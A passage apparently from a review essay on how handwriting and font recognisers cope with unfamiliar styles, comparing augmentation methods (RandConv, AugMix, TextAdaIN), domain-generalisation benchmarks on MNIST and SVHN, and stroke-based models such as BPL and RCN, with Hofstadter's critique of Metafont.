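None of these operations changes the design of a letter. The training set needs examples of both the a with a hook over its bowl and the plain round a, and the simplest source is a collection of fonts. OmniPrint and a similar generator, Synbols, can draw each symbol in a randomly chosen font. Font sampling varies the serifs, proportions, contrast between thick and thin strokes, and arrangement of the strokes. On its own, it produces clean, flat images without the irregularity of handwriting.

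Maton, van Gemert and colleagues, in *Exploiting synthetic images for real-world image recognition*, tried to use font digits as training material for reading handwriting. They drew the ten digits in 149 fonts, each at 47 angles, and normalised the images in the way MNIST does. They then restyled the digits with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which three networks train together:

1. A generator alters a font digit, changing as few pixels as it can.
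2. A discriminator tries to tell the generator's output from real MNIST digits, and the generator's loss falls when the discriminator fails.
3. A classifier tries to name the digit, and the generator's loss rises if the altered image gets the wrong name.

In principle, the generator can vary anything that differs between the two collections, including stroke shape, weight and texture, without anyone having to list the differences. But no fixed rule ensures that each image still matches its label. When 0.7% of the training images were real digits, the generator turned a 1 and a 2 into what looked like the same 8, and both images kept their old labels. Any other generative model used for restyling needs checking for the same fault.

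Maton and colleagues report that adding restyled digits to a small set of real ones improved accuracy on MNIST once there were more than 385 real ones, while adding plain font digits made almost no difference. Their raw results make this hard to accept. With 2.4% real images, networks trained only on MNIST digits score 68.9% on the test set labelled MNIST and 95.9% on the one labelled font. One would expect the reverse, so the labels may be wrong. If the second figure is really for MNIST, adding restyled digits lowered MNIST accuracy from 95.9% to 92.5%. Networks trained only on font digits classify handwritten digits poorly under either labelling, with 60% or 87% accuracy, so the 149 fonts evidently do not cover the ways people write digits.

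### Random convolution

Random convolution, or RandConv, leaves the strokes roughly in place and changes everything about their surface. Xu and colleagues process a colour image as follows:

1. Pick a filter size $k$ at random from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels.
2. Draw all the filter's weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$, which keeps the output in about the same range as the input.
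3. Compute each colour channel of each new pixel as a weighted sum over the $k$-by-$k$ block around the old pixel, in all three channels.
4. Either use the result in place of the image half the time, or always blend it with the original in a random proportion.

RandConv tends to give similar new values to places with similar surroundings in the original image, so regions keep their outlines while their colour and texture change. Detail smaller than the filter gets lost, which is a limit for letters because a 7-pixel filter is wider than most strokes in a 32-by-32 image. RandConv doesn't vary slant, proportions or the design of the glyph.

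Most of the method's benefit on digits seems to come from colour rather than texture. Xu and colleagues trained on MNIST and tested on four other sets of digits, described below. Passing one training image in ten through a filter one pixel wide, which remaps colours but cannot create texture, raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 69.2%. The full method reached 72.9%, so the one-pixel filter achieved about four-fifths of the full gain.

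Ordinary colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, reached only 57.0%. This is probably because MNIST digits are white on black, and jitter changes their shade of grey but still leaves them lighter than their background. A random filter can have negative weights, which produce dark digits on light backgrounds and digits in colours that contrast with their surroundings. *Associative Domain Adaptation* (2017), a paper on moving digit classifiers between data sets, randomly inverted its MNIST images for this reason.

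### Chains of alterations

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019, combines several simple alterations in one image. Its designers included Mu and Gilmer, who made MNIST-C. AugMix puts copies of an image through several short chains of random operations, such as a small rotation followed by a reduction in the number of grey levels. It averages the results with random weights and blends that average with the original. The consistency penalty trains the classifier to make similar predictions for the original and two such mixtures.

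The blending keeps the result close to the original even when one chain has badly distorted its copy. AugMix varies geometry and tone together, as far as its list of operations allows, but it doesn't introduce new glyph designs. Blending also changes thin strokes in a way that is barely noticeable in photographs. Averaging an upright 1 with a rotated 1 produces two faint crossed strokes, and nobody writes a 1 that way.

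AutoAugment and RandAugment also apply sequences of operations but don't blend the copies. AutoAugment searches for the sequences that work best, including the probability and strength of each operation. RandAugment drops the search and chooses operations at random, using the same strength for all of them.

### TextAdaIN

All the methods so far alter images before the network receives them. In *TextAdaIN*, Nuriel, Fogel and Litman instead alter the numbers inside a network that reads whole words. They suspected that such networks rely too heavily on small local cues, such as a curve that occurs only in the letter f in the training data. Word recognisers are especially prone to this because they make each prediction mostly from a narrow strip of the image.

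As evidence, Nuriel and colleagues made mild local changes to images, including noise, small masked areas and motion blur, which they report people could read through. With these changes, the share of words that SCATTER, a strong recogniser, read correctly fell from 85.7% to 54.8% on IAM, a set of English handwriting, and from 93.5% to 76.8% on ordinary text in photographs. They attribute the larger fall on handwriting to the smaller amount of training data.

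Their remedy adapts a technique for transferring the style of one picture to another, called adaptive instance normalisation. Let $a$ be a set of values inside the network, with mean $\mu(a)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(a)$, and let $b$ be another set. The technique gives $a$ the mean and spread of $b$:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(a, b) = \sigma(b)\,\frac{a - \mu(a)}{\sigma(a)} + \mu(b)$$

If $a$ consists of the values 1 and 3, and $b$ has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, the new values are 6 and 14. The values keep their order, so they still show where the network's activity is high and where it is low, but their mean and standard deviation now come from $b$.

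Style transfer normally changes the statistics of a whole image at once. TextAdaIN instead cuts the network's internal map of a word into five windows from left to right, or about one letter each, since English words average 4.7 letters. It then replaces each window's statistics with those of another window picked at random from the same batch of training images, separately for each feature and each row. This happens only during training, with a probability of 1% after each convolutional layer. Unlike averaging over altered copies at test time, it therefore adds no computation when the recogniser is in use.

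On IAM, TextAdaIN raised SCATTER's accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%, and on the French handwriting set RIMES from 93.3% to 94.4%. Gains on text in photographs were about half a point. It also added to the effect of ordinary augmentation under each of the schemes that Nuriel and colleagues tried. The improvement on altered IAM images was larger:

| Alteration | SCATTER | With TextAdaIN |
|---|---|---|
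| None | 85.7% | 87.3% |
| Added noise | 62.0% | 72.0% |
| Random pixels removed | 51.4% | 57.7% |
| Elastic distortion | 66.7% | 72.4% |
| Motion blur | 70.5% | 73.6% |
| Slant and rotation | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| Perspective | 74.0% | 75.2% |

The gains are largest where the alteration is local and smallest where it changes the geometry of the whole word, as expected from a method that perturbs local statistics. Even so, noise lowers the improved recogniser's score by 15 points.

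Nuriel and colleagues also raised the probability of swapping to 25%, and accuracy on unaltered words fell to 74.7%. Swapping whole-image statistics equally often did no harm. They conclude that recognisers depend on local statistics. But as they note, a swap can also give a letter the statistics of blank paper and erase it, and frequent erasure would harm any recogniser. The results on noisy words are better evidence for their explanation.

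### From MNIST to other digits

The most common test of these methods for symbols trains a network on MNIST alone and tests it on digits from elsewhere. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, set the pattern. They trained a small convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST digits, enlarged to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to colour format, and tested it on four sets:

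- USPS contains handwritten digits that look much like MNIST's.
- MNIST-M combines MNIST digits with patches of colour photographs, by taking the difference between the two in each colour channel.
- The synthetic digits, or SYN, come from computer fonts. The program that drew them varied the background, orientation, position, stroke colour and blur to imitate house numbers.
- SVHN contains the photographed house numbers that Jo and Bengio used.

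Since nobody can augment towards a style they don't know, Volpi and colleagues had the program search for hard images. Starting from a training image $x_0$ with label $y$, it looks for

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \left\{ -\ln p_y(x) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \lVert g(x) - g(x_0) \rVert^2 \right\}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the output of the network's last hidden layer. The first term favours images that the network gets wrong, and the second keeps the new image close to the old one in the network's features but lets its pixels change a lot. The program takes 15 small steps towards such an image and adds the result to the training set under the old label, without any check that a person would still read it as the same digit. It then trains further and may repeat the search.

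This improved accuracy on SVHN, MNIST-M and SYN but lowered it on USPS. Volpi and colleagues suggest that this is because USPS is already very similar to MNIST, so searching for hard images makes the training data less like USPS.

Later work has kept the test almost unchanged. *Single Domain Generalization with Model-aware Parametric Batch-wise Mixup* (2025) still trains a small convolutional network on the first 10,000 MNIST images. *Dealing with the Evil Twins* (2025) tries to stop networks from forgetting earlier random alterations as they train on new ones. It uses the same images but a plain three-layer network, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the rest.

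The best average comes from Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, whose method is called BiSDG. Close behind is SDGAM, from Yan, Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory*. The table compares these with earlier methods, including AdvST, which adjusts standard alterations during training to make them harder for the network. The figures are percentages of digits read correctly:

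| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.8 | 52.7 | 39.7 | 76.9 | 49.3 |
| Search for hard images (2018) | 35.5 | 60.4 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 54.6 |
| AutoAugment | 45.2 | 60.5 | 64.5 | 80.6 | 62.7 |
| RandAugment | 54.8 | 74.0 | 59.6 | 77.3 | 66.4 |
| RandConv, blended (2020) | 57.5 | 87.8 | 62.9 | 83.4 | 72.9 |
| AdvST | 67.5 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |
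| SDGAM (2025) | 70.2 | 79.8 | 82.8 | 89.1 | 80.5 |
| BiSDG (2026) | 70.1 | 85.2 | 79.8 | 96.0 | 82.7 |

Small differences between rows mean little. Xu and colleagues got an average accuracy of 53.5% from ordinary training, four points above the first row, and their accuracy on SVHN had a standard deviation of five points across runs. The 2018 method lowers accuracy on USPS compared with their baseline, but raises it slightly compared with the one in the table. The larger differences are harder to dismiss, since the average error rate falls by about two-thirds, from 50.7% in the first row to 17.3% in the last.

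MNIST-M gives the clearest evidence, because its digits have the same shapes as MNIST's. The fall in accuracy to 52.7% must therefore come from the new surface, which supports the view that ordinary networks depend on surface appearance. RandConv changes only the surface and raises accuracy to 87.8%, still well below the 98.9% that the same network gets on MNIST.

USPS digits differ little from the training digits in surface appearance, and RandConv gains only about four points over the baseline of Xu and colleagues. BiSDG, which also trains with rotated, slanted and rescaled digits, reaches 96.0%. These geometric changes may explain the difference, although RandAugment normally includes such changes too and scores only 77.3%.

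SVHN remains the hardest dataset. No method in the table gets much above 70%, yet Jo and Bengio's largest network, trained on house numbers, misclassified only 1.88% of them, so the images contain enough information to identify the digits. Style doesn't explain all of the shortfall. *An In-Depth Analysis of Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation for Digit Classification* (2024) points out that an SVHN image may show several digits. A network trained on MNIST doesn't learn to ignore neighbouring digits, and varying the texture or slant of single digits won't change that.

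### What the best scores depend on

The two most recent methods do more than vary the training images. BiSDG makes five groups of altered images, each with three kinds of alteration. One group has shifted colours, for instance, and another has rotated, moved and slanted digits. A small extra network summarises the style of a whole batch of images and uses the summary to rescale the classifier's features. BiSDG trains this network on the altered groups and the classifier on the original digits. Each prediction therefore depends partly on the other images in the batch. Because the method also adjusts to the style of the images it is classifying, its 82.7% is not purely a result of varied training.

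BiSDG also uses a consistency penalty. It searches for the small change to an image that most alters the prediction, and penalises the divergence that change causes. Without the penalty, the average falls from 82.7% to 79.2%, with the largest drop, about five points, on MNIST-M.

SDGAM varies features rather than images. It stores a tenth as many feature vectors as there are training images, and describes each new image partly as a weighted mixture of them. Some of the stored vectors are artificial, made by repeatedly moving a vector, with some noise, in the direction that increases the loss. Removing the artificial vectors lowers average accuracy only from 80.5% to 77.7%, while training without the stored mixtures lowers it to 51.7%. If this result holds up, most of SDGAM's gain comes from how it represents a digit, which fits poorly with the idea that variety explains the improvement.

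Heidari and colleagues claim that their method, BiSDG, gets the best result on all four test sets. But their table of digit results omits SDGAM, which three of them had designed, and RandConv. SDGAM does slightly better than BiSDG on SVHN and three points better on SYN, and RandConv does better on MNIST-M. BiSDG still has the best average.

A more general problem is that the researchers knew the four test sets, even though the network was not trained on them. Xu and colleagues chose how many original images to keep by looking at average accuracy on the four sets. Yan and colleagues tuned their settings on the digit benchmark and reported the best average from their search as their final result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz object to this practice. Everyone working on the test since 2018 has also known that the target digits come in colour and on cluttered backgrounds, and could choose alterations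 to match. The scores probably overstate how well these methods would do on a style that nobody had in mind.

### CLIP and the objection from coverage

The main objection to this view is that varied data may hide a weakness without removing it. A network trained on a thousand styles could have learned a separate way to read an A in each, in which case it would still misread an A in a new style. Jo and Bengio raised this possibility about their two filters, and the retraining results on MNIST-C give it some support.

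The best-known example comes from CLIP, a much larger model that Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021 in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained it on 400 million captioned images from the internet to give each image and its caption similar representations. CLIP can then classify images without examples of the task, which they call zero-shot classification. It compares an image with a short description of each category and picks the closest.

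CLIP did well on many sets of photographs, but it got only 88% of MNIST digits right. Logistic regression, which applies a single layer of weights directly to the pixels, does better. Radford and colleagues searched the training data and found almost nothing that looked like an MNIST digit. They concluded that CLIP does little about the underlying brittleness of neural networks and relies instead on the "naive assumption" that its training set is broad enough for every test image to resemble something in it.

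Defenders of varied data can answer that they would expect low accuracy on MNIST, because the training set lacked images like it. The comparison with logistic regression is also uneven, because that model had trained on thousands of labelled MNIST digits and CLIP on none. A fairer comparison is with networks that read digits in a style absent from their training. The MNIST-trained networks in the table above average between 49% and 83%, though on different and mostly harder images. A zero-shot score also depends on how well the model connects a picture of a 7 with the words describing it, so some of CLIP's errors may have little to do with reading the shape.

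There is also evidence that varied training can change which cues a network uses. Xu and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older network for classifying photographs, with and without random convolutions, then tested it on cue-conflict images that set an object's shape against its texture. Among answers that matched either cue, the share that matched shape rose from 25% with ordinary training to 55% with blended random convolutions. Memorising more textures would not explain this shift towards shape. These were photographs of objects, though, and texture still decided nearly half of these answers.

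The two sides disagree most about styles outside the training range. Accuracy should hold up on these styles if networks learn shape from sufficient variety, but should fall with distance from the nearest familiar style if they only learn to cover more styles. The available results lie between these predictions. On MNIST-C, training on the other alterations greatly improved accuracy on shifted digits but reduced it on striped ones.

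MNIST can no longer show whether varied training images are enough for the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 to recognise unfamiliar styles. Its digits appear in many online tutorials and papers, and most developers of leading models don't publish their training images. A near-perfect score from such a model would probably measure accuracy on a familiar style. Repeating the CLIP test would require symbols new to the model, such as ones in fonts drawn after its training ended, and a search of its training data like the one Radford and colleagues made.

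## The view that a model must represent strokes and parts

Any method of altering training images can produce only a limited range of variations. In 1982 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that no list of adjustments, however long, could produce every form of even one letter. Researchers who share his doubts think a model should represent how a symbol is built from strokes or other parts. The model might then recognise an A with features nobody listed in advance.

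### Hofstadter on the letter A

Hofstadter was responding to Metafont, a program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth that draws letters from numerical settings, such as the width of a serif or the height of a crossbar. *The Concept of a Meta-Font* (Knuth, 1982) includes Psalm 23 printed with 28 settings that change slightly from one character to the next, so the text starts in an old-fashioned typeface with serifs and ends in a modern one without them. Knuth asked in passing whether anybody really needs a font a quarter of the way from Baskerville to Helvetica.

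Hofstadter (1982), in *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, thought this remark made blending typefaces sound much easier than it is. All the letters in the psalm are variations on one typeface, Monotype Modern. To blend Baskerville with Helvetica, one would have to find features that both share and give each feature a setting. Blending any typeface with any other would take a single group of settings that covers every typeface.

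Such a machine would have to produce every possible A and nothing that isn't an A. Either condition is easy to meet alone. A program that prints every pattern of black and white pixels, in grids of every size, will eventually print every A, but it will also print every other black and white image. A Metafont program with one adjustable setting can produce infinitely many A's and nothing else, but they will all look much alike. Hofstadter claims that no finite group of settings can meet both conditions. His best evidence is that designers keep inventing new forms. The typeface Shatter, for example, is a version of Helvetica Medium Italic that looks like broken glass, and nobody choosing settings for Helvetica would have thought to include one for breakage. Somebody can add that setting afterwards, but then another designer will invent a form that the settings don't cover.

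Hofstadter likens this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and admits that the comparison is a metaphor. It can hardly be more than that for images of a fixed size. A 28-by-28 grid of black and white pixels has $2^{784}$ possible patterns, so a complete list of the A's among them would be finite, although nobody could compile it. The argument works better as a practical warning that people who list the ways a letter can vary will miss some. It doesn't show that a neural network must fail, because it concerns settings that each control a geometric feature, and a network's weights don't work like that. A classifier also has an easier task than Hofstadter's machine, because it only has to choose among 26 letters and never has to reject images that aren't letters.

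Hofstadter also denied that all A's have a common shape. The A in a typeface called Stop, for example, seems to lack both features one might expect every A to share, an open bottom and a closed top. He suggested that a letter consists of roles, such as crossbar, post and bowl, which the parts of a glyph can fill well or badly. Each role has several tests, and a part fills the role if it passes enough of them. Two strokes may share a role, one stroke may fill two, and some A's have no crossbar.

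The same role can occur in several letters, so if the crossbar of an A slants oddly, a reader can expect something similar in the E and T of that font. Recognising a glyph also involves choosing between letters. A post and a bowl in the right positions suggest a b, and a T whose post extends through its bar becomes a t. This part of the theory suits a classifier, which must also choose between symbols. But Hofstadter only sketched it, without listing tests or giving a rule for scoring them, so its accuracy could not be measured.

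### Bayesian Program Learning

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, built a working model that uses pen strokes instead of roles. Their method, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents each symbol as a small program for drawing it. BPL makes up a new symbol as follows:

1. Choose how many strokes it has. A stroke lasts from the moment the pen touches the paper until it lifts, and brief pauses divide it into smaller movements.
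2. Build each stroke from a library of common pen movements. The choice of each movement depends on the one before, and each gets its own size and curve.
3. Choose how each stroke relates to earlier ones. It may start at the beginning of one, at its end or somewhere along it, or it may start independently.

These choices define the symbol, $\psi$. To draw one example of it, BPL adds variation:

1. Change the curves and sizes slightly, as an unsteady hand would. Lake and colleagues call this motor noise.
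2. Pick an exact starting point for each stroke that fits its relation to the others.
3. Shift, stretch or slant the whole character.
4. Lay ink along the strokes and draw each pixel as black or white with the resulting probability.

Let $\theta$ stand for the strokes of one example, with all its variations, and $I$ for its image. For $M$ examples of the same symbol, the joint probability is

$$P(\psi, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_M, I_1, \dots, I_M) = P(\psi) \prod_{m=1}^{M} P(\theta_m \mid \psi)\, P(I_m \mid \theta_m)$$

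The middle factor, $P(\theta_m \mid \psi)$, models style. It makes a slightly slanted or shaky version of a symbol quite probable and a version with a stroke in the wrong place very improbable. BPL learns these probabilities and its library of movements from recordings of people drawing characters from 30 alphabets.

To classify an image, BPL has to work backwards from the ink to the strokes. A fast search proposes many ways of tracing the character, and a slower one adjusts the most promising until they fit. BPL keeps the five best drawing programs, $\psi_1$ to $\psi_5$, and gives each a weight $w_i$ according to how well it explains the image. It then tests whether those programs could also have produced a second image:

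$$P(I_2 \mid I_1) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, P(I_2 \mid \psi_i)$$

For this step BPL refits each program to the second image. The strokes may bend and move, but these changes lower the probability. In an example from Lake and colleagues, the logarithm of the score is −646 for an image of the same character, and −1,276 and −1,794 for images of two other characters. The first character's program needs only a few small changes to redraw the matching image, but very unlikely ones to redraw the others.

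### Omniglot and the one-shot test

Lake and colleagues tested BPL on Omniglot, a set they had collected of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Twenty people drew each character, for a total of 32,460 drawings, and the set records their pen movements as well as the images. The alphabets have 14 to 55 characters each and include Greek and Alienese, a script from the television series *Futurama*, according to *Measuring the Data Efficiency of Deep Learning Methods* (2019).

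In the original test, the reader sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must find the same character among 20 from that alphabet, all in one person's handwriting. This is one-shot classification, because the reader has a single example of each symbol. The models had trained on 964 characters from 30 other alphabets, and for a harder version Lake and colleagues cut this to two different selections of five alphabets:

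| Reader | Errors, 30 training alphabets | Errors, five training alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | |
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| Siamese network, built for this kind of comparison | 8.0% | |
| BPL without learned variation between examples | 11.0% | |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |
| BPL limited to one stroke | 14.0% | |
| Guessing | 95% | 95% |

BPL's lead over people means little, since the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. Its lead over the networks is large, but the comparison is slightly unfair because BPL had learned from recordings of pen movements, while the networks had only images. Still, limiting BPL to a single stroke raised its error rate to 14.0%, about the same as the ordinary network's, so splitting characters into parts seems to account for much of its success.

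The five-alphabet results are the best evidence for this view. With less training data, the convolutional network's error rate nearly doubled, while BPL hardly got worse. A model that already represents strokes and relations doesn't need hundreds of characters to learn them.

However, Omniglot does not test most of the style changes described so far. The symbols are new and the handwriting varies, but every character consists of thin dark lines on a plain background, with no serifs, textures or photographs. BPL's model of ink would also fit printed letters poorly, because the thick and thin parts of a Times New Roman A don't come from one pen of constant width.

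Lake and colleagues also acknowledge that people see more structure in characters than BPL represents. It doesn't explicitly encode symmetry or parallel lines, and it can't represent an optional part, such as the crossbar that some people put on a 7. A BPL program learned from a plain 7 would have to treat the crossbar as a mistake. Hofstadter's theory would handle this case more easily, since it allows optional roles that can be left empty.

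### The Recursive Cortical Network

The Recursive Cortical Network (RCN) represents outlines instead of pen movements, so it can handle thick letters and patterned backgrounds. George, Lehrach and colleagues at Vicarious, an AI company, introduced it in *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency* (2017). Like BPL, RCN is a generative model, meaning it describes how an image could have come about and classifies the image by finding the best explanation for it.

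Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) explains that RCN separates contours from surfaces. One part of the model represents the edges of an object and another represents the colour or texture between them. If a red A is redrawn in blue stripes, RCN can keep its description of the outline and change only its description of the surface. An ordinary convolutional network isn't designed with this division, and has to learn from examples that the stripes don't matter.

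RCN builds contours out of small pieces, and each piece can move a little so that the outline can bend. If the pieces moved independently, the outline could break into loose edges that the model might still mistake for an A. Lateral connections between neighbouring pieces therefore make them move together. To recognise an image, the model passes probabilities back and forth between its parts until it finds a combination of letter, position and outline that fits the image.

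George and colleagues report that RCN did better than deep networks on a test of reading text in photographs while using 300 times less training data. The developers report in their code notes, copied at Ecosyste.ms, that it reached about 97.7% accuracy on the full MNIST test set after training on 1,000 digits. Lou, Kansky and colleagues (2016), in *Generative Shape Models*, also trained an earlier Vicarious model on far fewer images than competing methods needed. All these results come from Vicarious, so they do not independently confirm each other.

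The company also tried RCN on CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites used to tell people from programs. A single model solved 66.6% of the strings from Google's reCAPTCHA and between 57% and 65% of those from three other makers. Convolutional networks trained on CAPTCHAs did badly when the letters were slightly further apart, while RCN stayed accurate. This is evidence that RCN is robust to changes in layout, though changing the spacing does not change the shape of any letter.

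Adjusting RCN to one CAPTCHA style raised its accuracy to as much as 90%. So the general model was still misreading many strings because of differences between styles, even though it represents contours and surfaces separately. Vicarious cites Hofstadter's problem of the letter A as its inspiration and says that RCN is still far from solving it.

### Redrawing a character in standard fonts

BPL and RCN have their parts built in. A designer can instead leave the network to find its own features and change the training task so that those features describe the symbol and not its style. Wang, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Scene Character Recognition by Learning Canonical Forms of Glyphs*, did this by making a network redraw each character in ordinary fonts. Their Character Generation and Recognition Network (CGRN) has four parts, which train together:

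- An extractor $E$ turns the photograph $x$ of a character into features.
- A classifier $C$ names the symbol from those features.
- A generator $G$ uses the same features to draw the symbol in Arial, Comic Sans, Courier New and Georgia. It also receives a code $z_i$ for each font.
- A discriminator $D$ tries to tell these drawings from the real glyphs.

If $t_i$ is the correct glyph in font $i$ and there are $m$ fonts, the drawing loss is

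$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big\lVert G(E(x), z_i) - t_i \big\rVert\right]$$

The complete objective combines this with the ordinary classification loss $L_{CR}$ and the discriminator's loss $L_D$:

$$\min_{E,\,C,\,G}\; \max_{D}\;\; \lambda L_{CR} + \lambda L_{\text{pixel}} - L_D$$

Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to reduce $L_D$ and the other parts' weights to increase it. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 100, so classification and drawing count much more than fooling the discriminator.

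They argue that features which have to produce four different fonts must contain as little font information as possible, but the objective doesn't enforce this. A photograph's features could record that the letter is an A with serifs, and the generator could draw the Arial A without using the serif information. The correct glyphs also depend only on the symbol, since every photographed A has the same Arial A as its target. Compared with a label, the targets mainly add information about which symbols look alike. Drawing an F in place of an E is penalised less than drawing an O, while the ordinary loss penalises both mistakes equally.

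The table gives accuracy on four sets of characters, most of them from photographs. IC03 and IIIT5K are in English. The baseline is VGG16, an older network that had already trained on photographs of objects, and CGRN's extractor starts from the same weights:

| Model | IC03 | IIIT5K | Chinese | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 84.5% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 96.3% |
| CGRN without drawing | 85.5% | 84.9% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
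| CGRN drawing one font | 86.8% | 85.5% | 89.1% | 97.4% |
| CGRN drawing four fonts | 87.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% | |

Most of the improvement on IIIT5K comes from changes to the classifier that are unrelated to drawing. Drawing adds between half a point and two points on the four sets. Using four fonts instead of one, which is meant to remove font information, adds only 0.1 to 0.3 points. That is about 15 characters on each of the English sets, and a second training run might give a different result. Wang and colleagues show some unusual letters that only the four-font version recognised correctly, but they did not measure accuracy separately on fonts missing from the training photographs.

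Drawing helped more in one test with whole words. Wang and colleagues added a generator and discriminator to ASTER, a word recogniser, and its accuracy on the ICDAR 2013 set rose from 91.8% to 94.4%. Its accuracy on two other sets rose by less than one percentage point.

### Removing style from the features

Adversarial training penalises style information directly. It adds a second classifier, $S$, which tries to name the font or writer from the extractor's features. In its general form, the objective is

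$$\min_{E,\,C}\; \max_{S}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln C_y(E(x)) + \lambda \ln S_z(E(x))\big]$$

Here $C_y$ is the probability that $C$ assigns to the correct symbol, and $S_z$ is the probability that $S$ assigns to the correct style. $S$ learns to raise $S_z$, while the extractor learns to lower it without making $C$ less accurate. If a training set has 100 equally common writers and the features contain no information about them, $S$ can do no better than assign each writer a probability of 0.01. Wang and colleagues mention a 2018 handwriting model by Zhang and colleagues that uses adversarial training, with printed characters as a guide, to learn features that do not depend on the writer.

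This can go wrong when styles and symbols are correlated. In the 90% training set of Colored MNIST, 70% of the digits from 5 to 9 are red and 70% of those from 0 to 4 are green. Even if the features recorded only a digit's shape, $S$ could predict its colour correctly 70% of the time. To reduce $S$ to chance, the features would have to discard the difference between low and high digits, which the classifier needs.

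One remedy is to give $S$ the label too, so that the extractor only has to remove style differences among images with the same label. This works for Colored MNIST. Suppose there are 1,000 images of low digits and 1,000 of high ones. Of the images with label 1, 900 are red and 100 are green, and three-quarters of each group are high digits. Once $S$ has the label, the shape no longer helps it predict the colour, so the extractor can keep the shape and discard the colour. For fonts, a designer can avoid the problem by making sure that every font in the training set includes every letter.

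A bigger difficulty is that $S$ learns to recognise only the training styles. If none of the training fonts has hollow strokes, the extractor is not trained to discard hollowness, and features from a hollow A might cause the classifier to mislabel it. Hofstadter's objection to lists of settings therefore applies here too, even though the designer never has to write the list down.

### Networks without built-in strokes

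Neural networks soon did well on Omniglot without any of this. In 2017, Snell and colleagues' prototypical networks reached about 98.8% in one-shot tests with five choices, and Finn and colleagues' MAML reached about 98.7%. Both use meta-learning, in which a network is trained on thousands of small one-shot tests made from the training characters. A prototypical network picks the example with features most similar to the test image's. MAML learns starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to new characters. Neither method represents strokes explicitly, so these scores look like strong evidence that a model doesn't need to.

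Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, replied that researchers had made the task easier. With 20 choices instead of five, the errors of the two methods rise to 4.0% and 4.2%. Even then, the choices come from different alphabets, so the task may only require telling a Greek letter from a Korean one. Researchers also increased the networks' training characters from 1,200 to 4,800 by counting each quarter-turn of a character as a new symbol.

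Lake and colleagues retrained a prototypical network on the original task. The table shows error rates with 20 choices, for different numbers of training characters:

| Reader | Different alphabets, 4,800 | Same alphabet, 3,856 | Same alphabet, 964 | Same alphabet, 146 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 4.0% | 6.0% | 13.7% | 30.1% |
| ARC | 2.5% | 1.5% | | |
| RCN | | | 7.3% | |
| BPL | | | 3.3% | 4.2% |
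| People | | | 4.5% | |

Most of the prototypical network's extra errors come from having fewer training characters. Moving to choices from one alphabet raised its error rate by two points, and part of that may also be due to the smaller training set. Removing the rotated characters raised it by almost eight points. Some of this increase may come from Lake and colleagues leaving out alphabets with fewer than 20 characters, which they did because each practice test needed 20 characters from the same alphabet.

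The attentive recurrent comparator (ARC) is the strongest counterexample to the view that a model must represent strokes. It alternates between two images, then predicts whether they show the same character. On same-alphabet tests it made fewer errors than BPL, although its training included rotated characters and random distortions. Lake and colleagues don't dispute the score, but they call the rotated characters "problematic" because people learn to read new characters after experience with only one or a few alphabets.

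This is a fair objection if the aim is to explain human learning, but it matters less to somebody who needs a working classifier, since rotated copies are very easy to make. The results suggest that built-in strokes are a substitute for training data. BPL is far better with 146 training characters, but a good network can match it with several thousand. A classifier doesn't have to draw, but Lake and colleagues also want one model that can draw and invent characters as well as recognise them. BPL's drawings are impressive. In 2015, judges shown drawings by BPL and by people picked out BPL's only 52% of the time.

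The easier versions of the test remained common. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) notes that most published work still used choices from different alphabets, but it uses the original tests with 20 choices. *Learning to Learn with Indispensable Connections* (2023) divides the characters into 1,200 for training and 423 for testing without regard to alphabet, and adds rotated copies. Sun and colleagues, who presented OmniPrint as a harder replacement for Omniglot, described recent Omniglot results as almost perfect. Those scores don't contradict the 2019 review if they come from the easier tests. Networks developed since the review may also have done better on the original task.

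### The dispute in 2026

The journal *Visible Language* reprinted Hofstadter's essay in April 2026. In an accompanying editorial, *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, Zender (2026) says the essay bears directly on current AI because a machine starts from a limited set of assumptions and leaves out other possibilities. This describes Metafont well, and also BPL, whose designers decided in advance what a stroke is. It's less clear that it describes a network trained on hundreds of millions of varied images, and Zender doesn't test one.

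Zender also discusses an alternative to roles. The type designer Adrian Frutiger laid the most widely used typefaces on top of one another and took the area where they overlapped as each letter's skeleton. A skeleton might help a classifier with ordinary text fonts, but it comes from the most conventional designs, and the A's that troubled Hofstadter were unconventional. Zender says many people would still argue that nobody knows exactly what defines an A.

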